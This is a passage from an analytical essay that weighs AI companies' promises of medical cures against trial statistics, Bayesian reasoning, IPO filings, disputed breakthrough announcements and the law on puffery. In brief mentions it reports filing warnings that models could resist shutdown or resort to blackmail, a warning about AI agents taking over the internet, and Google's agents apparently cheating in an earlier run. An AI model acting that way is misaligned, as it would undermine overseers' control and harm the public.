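Amodei has a good explanation for slow trials, which is that most drugs barely work. Suppose 20% of patients recover without treatment. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 290 patients in each group to detect a drug that raises this to 30%, but only about 10 to detect one that raises it to 80%. He points to the COVID vaccines, which regulators authorised after about nine months, and he thinks even that was too slow.

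However, a large benefit doesn't reduce the number of patients needed to find rare harms. To be 95% sure that a drug kills fewer than one patient in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 people without a death from it. A large benefit also doesn't make a disease develop faster. The vaccine trials were quick because many volunteers met the virus within weeks, whereas a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to follow healthy people until some of them fall ill. Zasocitinib has a large effect that shows within 16 weeks, yet Nimbus identified the compound in 2020 and, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), the FDA will decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027. Regulators might move faster for a deadly disease with no treatment, but the process would have to be six years shorter to take only one year.

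Surrogate endpoints could save more time, if doctors choose them well. In the 1990s the amount of HIV in a patient's blood proved a reliable early sign of whether a drug would prevent AIDS and death, and regulators used it to approve drugs sooner. Irregular heartbeats proved a misleading surrogate. Doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed them, until a trial found in 1989 that two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate.

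Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan depends entirely on surrogates, since nobody can wait decades for the outcome of each experiment. He says the most important missing piece may be a reliable marker of ageing. Candidates include "ageing clocks", which estimate age from measurements of the body. Insilico Medicine (2026) says patients on rentosertib became biologically younger by six different clocks. Nobody has yet shown that lowering the age these clocks estimate makes people live longer.

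Simulation might also replace some tests. Researchers are developing organs-on-chips, small devices lined with living human cells, and "digital twins", computer models of a patient. The US Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests in 2022, and *Need for NAMs*, a review of drug failures since 1963, argues for replacing them. Better tests before phase 1 could raise the success rate of trials in people, but would not shorten them.

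Computer models can already help companies decide which trials to run. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes one that predicts whether a drug will win approval. Given a drug that succeeded and one that failed, it ranks the successful one higher about four times in five. Suppose a company used such a model to discard the lower-scoring half of its candidates. If the scores follow bell curves, a success rate of 10% would rise to about 17%, but the company would also discard about one in seven of the drugs that would have worked. These estimates are optimistic, because the model's key inputs include trial results, which a company doesn't have when it chooses its candidates.

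### What has support, and what to watch for

AI already shortens the search for molecules and supplies more of them, and it may make them safer. If nothing else improved, those gains would produce somewhat more drugs a little sooner. Nobody has demonstrated that AI can choose targets that work much more often in patients, or that trials for slow diseases can take only a year or two, and the promise of a compressed century depends on both.

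Even a century of progress might not deliver everything on the list. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and infers that we are on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At 2% a year, the rate falls by 64% in 50 years and by 87% in 100. The 95% reduction he thinks possible would take about 148 years, and achieving it in ten would require a fall of 26% a year. Some of the past decline also came from people smoking less, which better laboratory research can't speed up. Control of infectious disease is the best supported of his medical predictions, because vaccines have already eliminated several diseases from whole countries and vaccine trials can be short.

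The FDA's decision on zasocitinib will probably bring headlines about the first AI drug, but it should hardly change anyone's view of the promise to cure most diseases. The drug's results are so good that approval is likely whether or not AI is about to transform medicine.

The success rate in phase 2 is more informative. Suppose 50 more AI-designed drugs complete that phase. If 30 succeed, the result is about 58 times as likely under a true success rate of 60% as under the historical 40%. If only 25 succeed, the result is equally likely under both rates. A reader should count all the drugs that entered the phase, including any that companies quietly dropped, and look separately at drugs with new targets.

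Readers can also check the promise against how long trials take. Rentosertib's lead investigator told Insilico Medicine that approval takes three to four years from the start of phase 3 if all goes well. For cures to arrive by the end of 2036, the last year of Amodei's window, their phase 3 trials must begin by about 2033, unless trials become much faster by then. Trial registries are public, so anyone will be able to look up whether they list large trials of treatments meant to prevent Alzheimer's or cure the common cancers, or mostly trials of drugs meant to slow a disease.

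## Weighing the speaker and the announced results

Clinical trials and growth statistics will take years to show whether the promises about medicine and the economy are true. Until then, most people have little to go on except what AI companies tell them. How strongly a promise counts as evidence depends on how much more likely the speaker is to make it if it is true than if it is false.

### A speaker with shares to sell

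Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) quotes Amodei telling investors in a promotional video that "if we do this right" AI can bring "an age of miracles". The company had already made a more detailed promise in its *Form S-1* (2026), which companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before such a sale. LBC's *AI can help cure cancer, Anthropic suggests in filing* quotes the company's hope of "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases.

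Suppose the claim that AI will cure most major diseases by the end of 2036 has the 5% prior suggested earlier. (The probabilities in these examples are invented.) A chief executive selling shares is perhaps 95% likely to promise this if the cures are coming, and 80% likely if they aren't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so hearing the promise raises the probability only to 5.9%.

This calculation doesn't imply that anyone is lying. Amodei has made similar predictions since 2024 and probably believes them, but a sincere optimist would believe them whether or not the cures were coming. His predictions would be much stronger evidence if they depended on facts that outsiders can't see. If Anthropic's executives had unpublished trial results, and named a disease and a date only when those results were good, the ratio could be very high.

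A promise from an interested speaker is evidence that it is false only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true, though some listeners treat any such promise as evidence against itself. Silence would be a better reason for doubt. On the same figures, the executive says nothing about cures 5% of the time if they are coming and 20% of the time if they aren't, so silence would have a ratio of 1/4 and would cut the probability from 5% to 1.3%.

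### A speaker who seems to lose by speaking

If a speaker said something against their own interest, American courts may admit second-hand testimony about it that they would otherwise exclude. The reasoning is that people seldom risk their money or freedom by saying something they don't believe. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their systems, and Altman agreed, although this would delay products that their own companies hope to sell. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Amodei warned in the same month that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet.

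These warnings are evidence about how capable AI will become. A reader might think there is a 30% chance that "powerful AI", as Amodei defines it, will arrive by 2030. She might also think the head of a laboratory is 20% likely to call for a slower pace if it will arrive by then, but only 2% likely if it won't, because he would be giving up sales for nothing. Since the call is ten times as likely in the first case, hearing it raises her probability to 81%.

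However, a company that calls its product dangerous is also telling customers and investors that the product works. In the filing, as quoted by Boston 25 News, Anthropic's founders write that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which warns about the technology while also boasting of its power. Companies already in the lead may also benefit from a slowdown that binds everyone.

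A company also gives up less by calling for a general slowdown than by slowing down alone. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. If such motives make the call 10% likely even when powerful AI is not near, the ratio drops from 10 to 2 and the reader's probability rises only to 46%.

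If alarm sold shares, as the objection assumes, Anthropic should have been most alarming when it addressed investors, but thezvi finds that its IPO filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gives the opposite impression, citing warnings that models could "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail. Boston 25 News compares the 93 pages, out of 335, with 38 pages of risks in the filing of SpaceX, another AI developer. But a long list of risks protects a company against lawsuits, so its length is weak evidence of what the founders fear. A ratio nearer to 2 than to 10 seems right for the September warnings.

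Even a fully credible warning about AI's power can leave the promised cures unlikely. Suppose the reader thinks the cures have a 15% chance of arriving by 2036 if powerful AI arrives by 2030, and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The warning raises her overall probability of the cures from about 5% to 7.5% if its likelihood ratio is 2, or to 12% if the ratio is 10. Either increase is larger than the one from Amodei's promise to investors, because nobody could assume beforehand that he would give the warning.

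### Watching what companies do

People often advise judging executives by their actions rather than their words. Anthropic's spending fits a belief in rapid progress. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

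However, the same spending would make sense for a company that expected to sell a lot of office software but cure no diseases, or for one whose executives doubted the promise but feared falling behind their rivals. Most of the money isn't due for years, and only $69.8 billion is due within twelve months. By thezvi's account, Anthropic had so far spent less than $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors by June.

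Hiring is even harder to interpret. Thezvi puts Anthropic's staff at about 5,300, or one employee for every $6.6 million of yearly revenue. A company that expected AI to do most of its work soon might hire few people because it wouldn't need them for long, or many because it wanted to reach that point before its competitors.

The share price is weak evidence too. Executives who were certain of vast profits might prefer to borrow rather than sell part of the company, since lenders have no claim on those profits. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they closed at $97.17 on the first day, so buyers on the stock market valued them more highly than the price the company accepted. But Anthropic needed cash to pay for computing, and $83 a share already valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

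WGCU also reports that the seven founders sold more than 23 million shares. Anthropic (2026) puts the number sold by existing shareholders at 23,648,646, worth about $1.96 billion. The sale isn't strong evidence of lost faith, because those shares are only about 0.2% of the company, and anyone whose fortune is in one company's shares has a good reason to sell a few, whatever they expect. Nor is it strong evidence of confidence that the founders kept the rest, since their sale agreement restricts further sales for up to 365 days, according to The Tech Portal.

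At best, this conduct shows that the founders believe what they say, which was never the main doubt. Stronger evidence would be an action that benefits them only if the particular promise comes true. For example, a company could agree to refund its customers unless regulators approve a cure for a named disease by 2032.

### Five questions about an announced breakthrough

Announcements of results offer something that promises don't, which is finished work for outsiders to inspect. Five questions help to separate the work from the publicity:

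1. Is the result new?
2. Who checked it, and were they independent of the company?
3. What did the company release?
4. How much did people contribute?
5. How many failures went unreported?

Four announcements show how much the answers can change a claim.

| Announcement | The claim | What checking has shown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Erdős problems, October 2025 | GPT-5 found solutions to ten unsolved problems | The solutions were already in print |
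| Google's operating system, May 2026 | AI agents built it from a single prompt for $916.92 | Outsiders had no code, prompt or logs to check |
| Anthropic's enzyme system, September 2026 | Claude discovered a system resembling CRISPR | Its function is unknown, and another group says it found the system first |
| OpenAI's mathematics, October 2026 | An unreleased model produced 722 manuscripts on open problems | OpenAI withdrew three and revised 14; many still lack a full check |

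The first claim failed because the results weren't new. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed, which was useful but wasn't original mathematics. The researchers could have avoided the mistake by asking Bloom first. They admitted it and deleted most of their posts.

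The novelty of the enzyme system is harder to judge. The system consists of short, repeating pieces of DNA beside two genes, in viruses that infect bacteria. Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years but had not yet published. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had used Anthropic's models for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with the models. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication, that it had not trained Claude on any users' transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to those transcripts.

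Outsiders can't yet settle this dispute, which affects both who deserves credit and how strong the evidence is for Claude's ability. If Claude found the system without the Danish group's material, the achievement is real evidence of ability even though the group got there first, but it is much weaker evidence if Anthropic trained Claude on the group's findings. OpenAI faces a similar complaint over its September 2026 claim to have solved one case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge allege that the company gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

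Mathematics allows unusually strict checking because authors can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts have such a proof. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem.

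The other results depend on human readers. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing the website Retraction Watch, reports that on 7 October, one day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found it.

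Infobae's account, from late November, mentions no further withdrawals, but that is weak reassurance. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts usually need months or years to check a major result. Some of these papers may take longer because they are so badly written. Information Age reports that a senior mathematician looked up one of his favourite problems and couldn't follow the solution.

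The most prominent endorsement of the enzyme system came from Feng Zhang, a pioneer of gene editing, who called the work "genuinely intriguing". But Anthropic released that comment, and a company is unlikely to release an unfavourable one. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* includes comments from scientists who had no part in the work. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota found the results very interesting but noted that they "don't demonstrate gene editing". Shares of gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement, before investors had such opinions to consider.

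Google's operating system shows why the third and fourth questions matter. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including the two who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, examined the company's account. The "single prompt" turned out to be "many thousands of lines" long. Google said that nobody had guided or corrected the agents during the final run, but it did not define what counted as guidance or correction. It also didn't make clear whether anyone had restarted or approved anything, or how many attempts had come before. In one earlier run the agents appeared to cheat, so Google's team added safeguards and started again.

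Building a simple operating system is also a common exercise for students, and the code for many such systems is online. Google said the agents might have copied such code but reported no test for it. It released only a short video, the exact cost and the amount of text processed, so nobody else could test for copying. Rabanser and colleagues still say the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work for long periods without getting stuck, which is a smaller but better-supported claim than Google's.

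In the enzyme project, people chose the type of enzyme, wrote the initial instructions and carried out every laboratory experiment. In between, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look, which would have taken an expert weeks or months. The time saved was at the very start of a long process. CRISPR took more than 35 years to get from the same stage, when researchers first saw unexplained repeats, to an approved treatment. In a speech to the UN Security Council, Amodei called the finding preliminary but also predicted "profound progress in the near future" against ancient diseases.

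OpenAI did better than most companies on the fifth question because it gave a figure for the number of attempts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the published manuscripts into 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, at most about 9% of the problems led to a published family.

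The number of attempts matters because a model that fails at thousands of problems has thousands of chances to produce a convincing mistake. If 1% of its failures produced a wrong proof that passed for a right one, about 37 of the 372 results would be wrong. At 5%, about 190 would be wrong, or just over half. This danger applies only to the 58% of results without proofs in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted by Infobae, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would show which kinds of mathematics are still beyond it.

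Sutherland's expectation also gives sceptics reason for caution. In October 2025 OpenAI's staff mistakenly said that their model had solved ten open problems. But anyone who concluded from their mistake that AI was nowhere near solving such problems was probably wrong within a year.

### How the law treats promises

The law gives speakers some reason to be careful, though less than many people assume. Courts don't punish "puffery", a boast so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable person would rely on it. An English case shows the limit of this protection. In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. Louisa Carlill used it, fell ill and claimed the money. The company said the offer was a mere puff, but the Court of Appeal made it pay, partly because the advertisement mentioned £1,000 that the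 company had deposited in a bank to show its sincerity.

"An age of miracles" is almost certainly puffery, while a promise to halve deaths from cancer by 2032 would be harder to dismiss as puffery. The law therefore gives speakers a reason to make promises too vague to check.

American law also protects many specific forecasts. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors can't win damages over a company's forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. This protection, called a safe harbour, applies only to private lawsuits, so it doesn't stop the SEC from acting.

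The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public, so Anthropic couldn't rely on it for the forecasts in its filing or its video for investors. Buyers can also sue over a false statement of an important fact in such a filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them. But even without the safe harbour, courts may decide that specific warnings kept a forecast from being misleading, which helps explain the 93 pages of risks. The Supreme Court also held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honest opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, although leaving out facts that undermine it can mislead investors. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly and it reports to the SEC, its later forecasts can qualify for the safe harbour.

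Regulators have mostly pursued false claims about what a product can already do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. All the companies in this table settled.

| Regulator and company | What the company claimed | What the regulator alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, Delphia, 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to guide investments | It had no such system | $225,000 penalty |
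| SEC, Presto Automation, 2025 | Its AI took restaurant orders without human help | People had to help with most orders | Order against further violations, no fine |
| FTC, DoNotPay, 2024–25 | Its "robot lawyer" could do a lawyer's work | It had never tested this | $193,000 and a notice to customers |
| FTC, accessiBe, 2025 | Its AI could make any website meet accessibility guidelines | It often could not | $1 million |
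| FTC, Workado, 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | Tests on general text found 53% | Duty to have evidence for future claims |

False claims about AI can also lead to criminal charges. In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the SEC accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases when contract workers were making them by hand.

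None of these cases concerned a prediction about cures or economic growth. Readers are therefore mistaken to assume that executives "couldn't legally say it if it weren't true" when it comes to the boldest promises, even if that assumption is reasonable for a statement about last quarter's sales.

The threat of lawsuits still seems to affect the wording. In September Amodei wrote that AI "could" cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. The passage LBC quotes from the October filing uses "potentially" instead of "could" and gives no timeframe. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports even more cautious wording elsewhere in the filing, where Anthropic defines its "Company Purpose" as developing advanced AI for humanity's benefit and then writes, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

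Anthropic is equally careful about its own growth. It describes Claude as having "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history", but IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* notes that the company also tells investors not to expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates. Any company that has just multiplied its revenue would write something similar, so the warning is weak evidence against explosive economic growth. The missing dates for the cures are a little more informative, because Amodei gave dates a month earlier, when he wasn't writing for investors who could sue.

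These documents are meant to protect people who buy shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should also have to write a second document about the risks to everybody else. OpenAI's filing is still secret. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that the company submitted it confidentially in June, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* says that OpenAI doesn't plan to sell shares to the public until 2027. OpenAI will have to publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Readers will then be able to check how much of Altman's promised "discovery of all of physics" appears in a document that investors can sue over.

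## When what a claim asks for is evidence against it

People who promise great benefits from AI usually want something in return, such as money, electricity, lighter regulation or trust. Some sceptics treat the request itself as a reason to doubt the promise. This is the demand argument, and it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A speaker makes a claim and asks for something from the people who accept it.
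2. Speakers are more likely to ask for that thing if the claim is false than if it is true.
3. The request therefore lowers the probability of the claim.

The conclusion follows from Bayes' rule, so any dispute has to be about the second premise. Suppose a reader gives a claim a prior of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and thinks the request is three times as likely if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is then 1/3, which lowers the odds to 1 to 27 and the probability to about 3.6%. If the request is equally likely either way, the probability stays at 10%, however much the speaker asks for. If the request is more likely when the claim is true, it raises the probability.

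### The alchemist and the vaccine

In Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*, an alchemist convinces a priest that he can turn quicksilver into silver, then sells him the recipe for forty pounds. The priest might have wondered why a man who could make silver wanted his money. Suppose the priest gave the claim a 1% chance at first, and thought that a fraud would ask for money 60% of the time and a real maker of silver only 5% of the time. A fraud would then be 12 times as likely to ask, so the request should have cut the probability to less than 0.1%.

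The demand argument works against the alchemist because he asks for money while saying he can already make silver. Amodei and Altman also ask investors for money, but they say their companies will have far more powerful systems later, after buying a great many chips, so they would need money now even if they were right. The argument would work against an AI company that claimed to own a machine that could earn unlimited sums today and still asked the public for their savings.

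People making a true claim may also ask for a great deal. In 1954 the organisers of the trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine asked the parents of more than a million American schoolchildren to let them take part, and hundreds of thousands of the children received injections of an unproven product. But testing a useless vaccine would have required the same request, so the request was not evidence for or against the vaccine. The trial's design was mild evidence in Salk's favour, because people who expect to fail seldom agree to a test this strict. Many children received a placebo, neither they nor their doctors knew who had received the vaccine, and Thomas Francis, a scientist outside Salk's laboratory, analysed the results.

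In April 1955 Francis reported that the vaccine worked, and the government licensed it within hours. Some batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Salk's claim was true, but hurrying the checks on the factories was still a mistake.

### Money, checks and beliefs

The two cases suggest sorting requests by what the speaker wants people to give up. (The ratios in this table are illustrative.)

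| What the speaker wants | Example | When it counts against the claim | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | "Invest in our data centres" | If the claim is true, the speaker shouldn't need them | Usually about 1, but 1/12 for the alchemist |
| Freedom from ordinary checks | "Decide today", "tell nobody", "trust us" | A check would expose a false claim but cost a true one little | Often 1/2 to 1/10 |
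| The surrender of other beliefs | "Forget what you know about drug trials" | Good evidence supports those beliefs | As low as that evidence is strong |

A request for resources is usually weak evidence against a claim because almost every project needs money, but a request to skip a check can be much stronger evidence. An audit or a second opinion takes an honest speaker some time, but it may end a dishonest speaker's scheme. Fraudsters therefore have more reason to rush people, and Macquarie University's *Please explain why do people fall for implausible scams* warns that anyone can fall for a scam under pressure. Large promises also help fraudsters. *Call to Claim your Prize*, a study of mass-marketing scams, found that people were more susceptible when they focused on the reward and played down the risk.

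Secrecy can accompany true claims as well as false ones. The blood-testing company Theranos raised more than $700 million while keeping outside scientists away from its machines by calling them trade secrets, and the machines did not work as it claimed. The Manhattan Project was also urgent and secret, relied on the word of a few physicists, and cost about $2 billion, yet it produced an atomic bomb. Its secrecy had an obvious purpose in wartime, so a sound project would have been about as secretive as an unsound one. The American government also spent more as the evidence grew, starting with $6,000 for experiments and spending most of the $2 billion after Fermi's reactor had worked.

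The same test gives mixed results for AI. *Solve Everything* gives institutions until about August 2027 to change course. Manifestos nearly always announce a closing window, whether or not their predictions are sound, so the deadline should barely change how likely a reader thinks the predictions are. Andreessen's claim that any deceleration of AI will cost lives is more suspicious, because he uses the promise of saved lives to oppose a whole class of checks. Anthropic's decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company invites more checking, which makes its statements about what its systems can do somewhat more believable. It does little to make the promised cures more believable, because an evaluator who studies whether a model is dangerous won't find out whether it can prevent Alzheimer's disease.

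### Pascal's scams

In July 2012 the computer scientist Nick Szabo wrote a blog post about "Pascal's scams", which he defined as movements or belief systems in which people are asked to hope for, or worry about, very improbable outcomes with very large consequences. He was writing about cases where the evidence is poor. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is worth a life of religious observance. According to *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Szabo confirmed that he had in mind "singularitarians", who expect machines to surpass human intelligence and transform the world.

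Szabo's example is a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1 billion, which seems to justify almost $1 million worth of effort. He objected that low probabilities in ordinary life are seldom like the known odds of a lottery. They usually reflect a lack of good evidence, and he thought this caused at least three problems:

- Nobody can tell a 1-in-1,000 chance from a one-in-a-billion chance. The blog post *Probability* (2013), which reprints this part of his argument, gives his reason, which is that a little more evidence could change such an estimate enormously.
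- The consequences are as uncertain as the probability. People easily overlook the bad ones, and steps meant to bring about a utopia might lead to something worse than the present.
- Believers can't propose an affordable test that would count heavily against the claim, or the results would arrive only after they had committed themselves.

The first problem doesn't by itself make the gamble a bad one. If the two chances in Szabo's example are equally plausible, the overall chance is about 1 in 2,000, and the gamble is still worth about $500,000 to someone who doesn't mind risk. Szabo also argued that new evidence is at least as likely to divide a poorly supported probability by some factor as to multiply it by that factor. In fact, division must be more likely. If an estimate of 1 in 1,000 had an even chance of becoming 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, it should have been their average, about 1 in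 200, from the start. For 1 in 1,000 to be right, a fall to 1 in 10,000 must be ten times as likely as a rise to 1 in 100.

Poor evidence is a better reason to pay for more evidence than to refuse outright. Suppose someone offers the billion-dollar gamble for $300,000. At a chance of 1 in 2,000, the buyer expects to gain $200,000. Now suppose a $10,000 investigation would show which of the two chances is correct. She would then decline half the time and pay for something worth $1 million the other half, which raises her expected gain to $340,000 after the cost of the investigation. If the seller insists on an answer before she can investigate, her expected gain is $140,000 lower, even though the gamble is still worth taking.

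This makes Szabo's third problem the most serious, because it removes the chance to investigate. Amodei's medical promises mostly avoid it because they have deadlines, and large trials will have to start years before then. Altman's "discovery of all of physics" does have this problem, since it is due only "eventually".

Szabo took his idea of a poorly supported probability from the philosopher James Franklin. In *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, Franklin contrasts philosophers, who can invent strange possibilities at leisure, with people who must make real decisions, such as safety engineers at nuclear power plants. Having little evidence about how likely a meltdown is doesn't justify ignoring the possibility, and the same is true of a cure.

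On LessWrong, defenders of the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, complained that Szabo had misrepresented it. They said it had rejected appeals to tiny probabilities and considered disaster quite likely. A critic answered that a likely disaster isn't enough to justify a donation, because the charity would also have to succeed where everyone else failed. An optimist's request for money can have the same problem. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of curing a disease, and a particular research fund has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making the difference between a cure and no cure. The fund will probably advertise the 20%, but a donor should use a figure of at most 1 in 1,000.

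### How paying changes who asks

Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, imagines a stranger who claims to be a stranded alien, asks for $20 to repair his ship, and promises to return with enough wealth to create a utopia. Cohen argues that if everybody on a planet paid, con artists claiming to be aliens would soon absorb almost everything people produced. He suggests telling the stranger that you would gladly help a real alien, but that money given to an impostor now won't be there when a real one arrives, so you need some evidence first.

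Suppose one real alien and nine impostors arrive each year, so that any claimant has a 10% chance of being real. If people start paying and the number of impostors rises to 99, the chance falls to 1%, even though the real alien has done nothing differently. Something similar happens to victims of fraud. The Macquarie article describes "recovery scammers", who look for recent victims in support forums and promise to get their money back.

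Cohen's example is unusually favourable to the sceptic because generosity can't create more real aliens. When investors fund companies that design drugs with AI, however, some able chemists join the field, along with some people who merely add "AI" to a business plan. The average claim becomes less believable only if the second group grows faster. That depends largely on how well investors check claims. Cohen's advice to ask for evidence before paying is good in either case.

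### Promises that create obligations

The sociologist Harro van Lente argued in 1993 that promises about technology create obligations even when everyone involved is sincere. A researcher says that a technology could do something valuable. Funders and companies come to see this as a goal the field ought to achieve, and they pay for the work. The researcher now has to deliver, and competitors feel obliged to join in case they are left behind. All of this can happen without anyone learning anything new about whether the goal is achievable.

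Making such a promise can help it come true. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling. Chip companies adopted the doubling as a target, planned their research around it, and kept it going for decades. So a request for resources may not be evidence for or against a promise, even though granting the request makes the promise more likely to come true.

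Money isn't always enough to produce the promised benefits, though. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, gives the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the American government spent about $1 billion in the 1980s. The initiative's supporters promised general advances in AI and new military abilities, and they worried that Japan would achieve them first. The programme failed even by its own standards.

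Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies this line of research to AGI. Ordinary hype rises and collapses within a few years, but what he calls "deep hype" can attract money for much longer because it promises a transformation too distant and vague for anyone to check now. Vagueness also helps a promise survive disappointment, because people can redefine a transformation of civilisation more easily than a specific product such as insulin, which they would know had failed. He adds that hype creates the impression that an opportunity is about to close, and that some believers use the magnificent future they expect to justify sacrifices today.

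His description fits Altman's essay better than it fits a forecast of cures by 2036. It also doesn't establish the second premise of the demand argument. The paper is theoretical and draws on statements by AI industry leaders. To estimate a likelihood ratio, someone would also have to count how often urgency, vagueness and calls for sacrifice accompanied promises that came true, as they did with the atomic bomb.

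The AI Now Institute makes a related complaint when it calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If a machine will soon solve every problem, building it seems to take priority over every other way of solving them. Someone who expects AGI to make scientific discoveries might even conclude that governments can stop funding science. Granting such a request is especially risky, because people who give up the alternatives will have nothing to fall back on if the promise fails. That risk is a reason to keep the alternatives, but it has no bearing on whether AGI will arrive.

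### Worsening the climate in order to repair it

In October 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued for building AI data centres at full speed despite their emissions. He thought people would miss their climate goals anyway, and preferred to bet on AI to solve the problem. The philosopher Tanya de Villiers-Botha (2025), in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, rejects that bet. Her chapter in the book *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries* argues roughly as follows:

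1. Nobody knows how to build a machine that surpasses people in every kind of intelligence. Even if it existed, it might take too long to find an answer.
2. A more limited machine is more likely, but it could lack the particular abilities the problem requires.
3. Climate change is hard to stop largely because many governments and companies would have to act against their short-term interests. A plan that persuades them, works and is morally acceptable may not exist.
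4. Failure is therefore much more likely than success, while the harm from extra emissions is already known.
5. We should not accept that harm for such an uncertain benefit.

De Villiers-Botha's third step is the most persuasive, because even a good plan is of little use if nobody carries it out. But an invention can make co-operation easier. If AI helped engineers design power plants that produced electricity more cheaply than burning coal, companies would have a selfish reason to switch. De Villiers-Botha accepts that a cheap solution might turn up.

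The move from the fourth step to the fifth needs more support. A gamble that will probably fail can still be worthwhile if the attempt does little enough harm. De Villiers-Botha says the attempt could lead to human extinction, but data centres alone could not plausibly do that much damage. The International Energy Agency estimated that they used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, though their use is growing fast. Schmidt's argument also has a gap, because every additional tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the warming even if the world is going to miss its targets.

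Neither of them gives a reason to think that Schmidt's wanting more data centres makes superintelligence less likely. He would probably want them whether or not superintelligence could repair the climate, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. De Villiers-Botha objects that the claim is already improbable and that acting on it would be expensive, and both points could be right even without the demand argument.

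### When a claim requires giving up other beliefs

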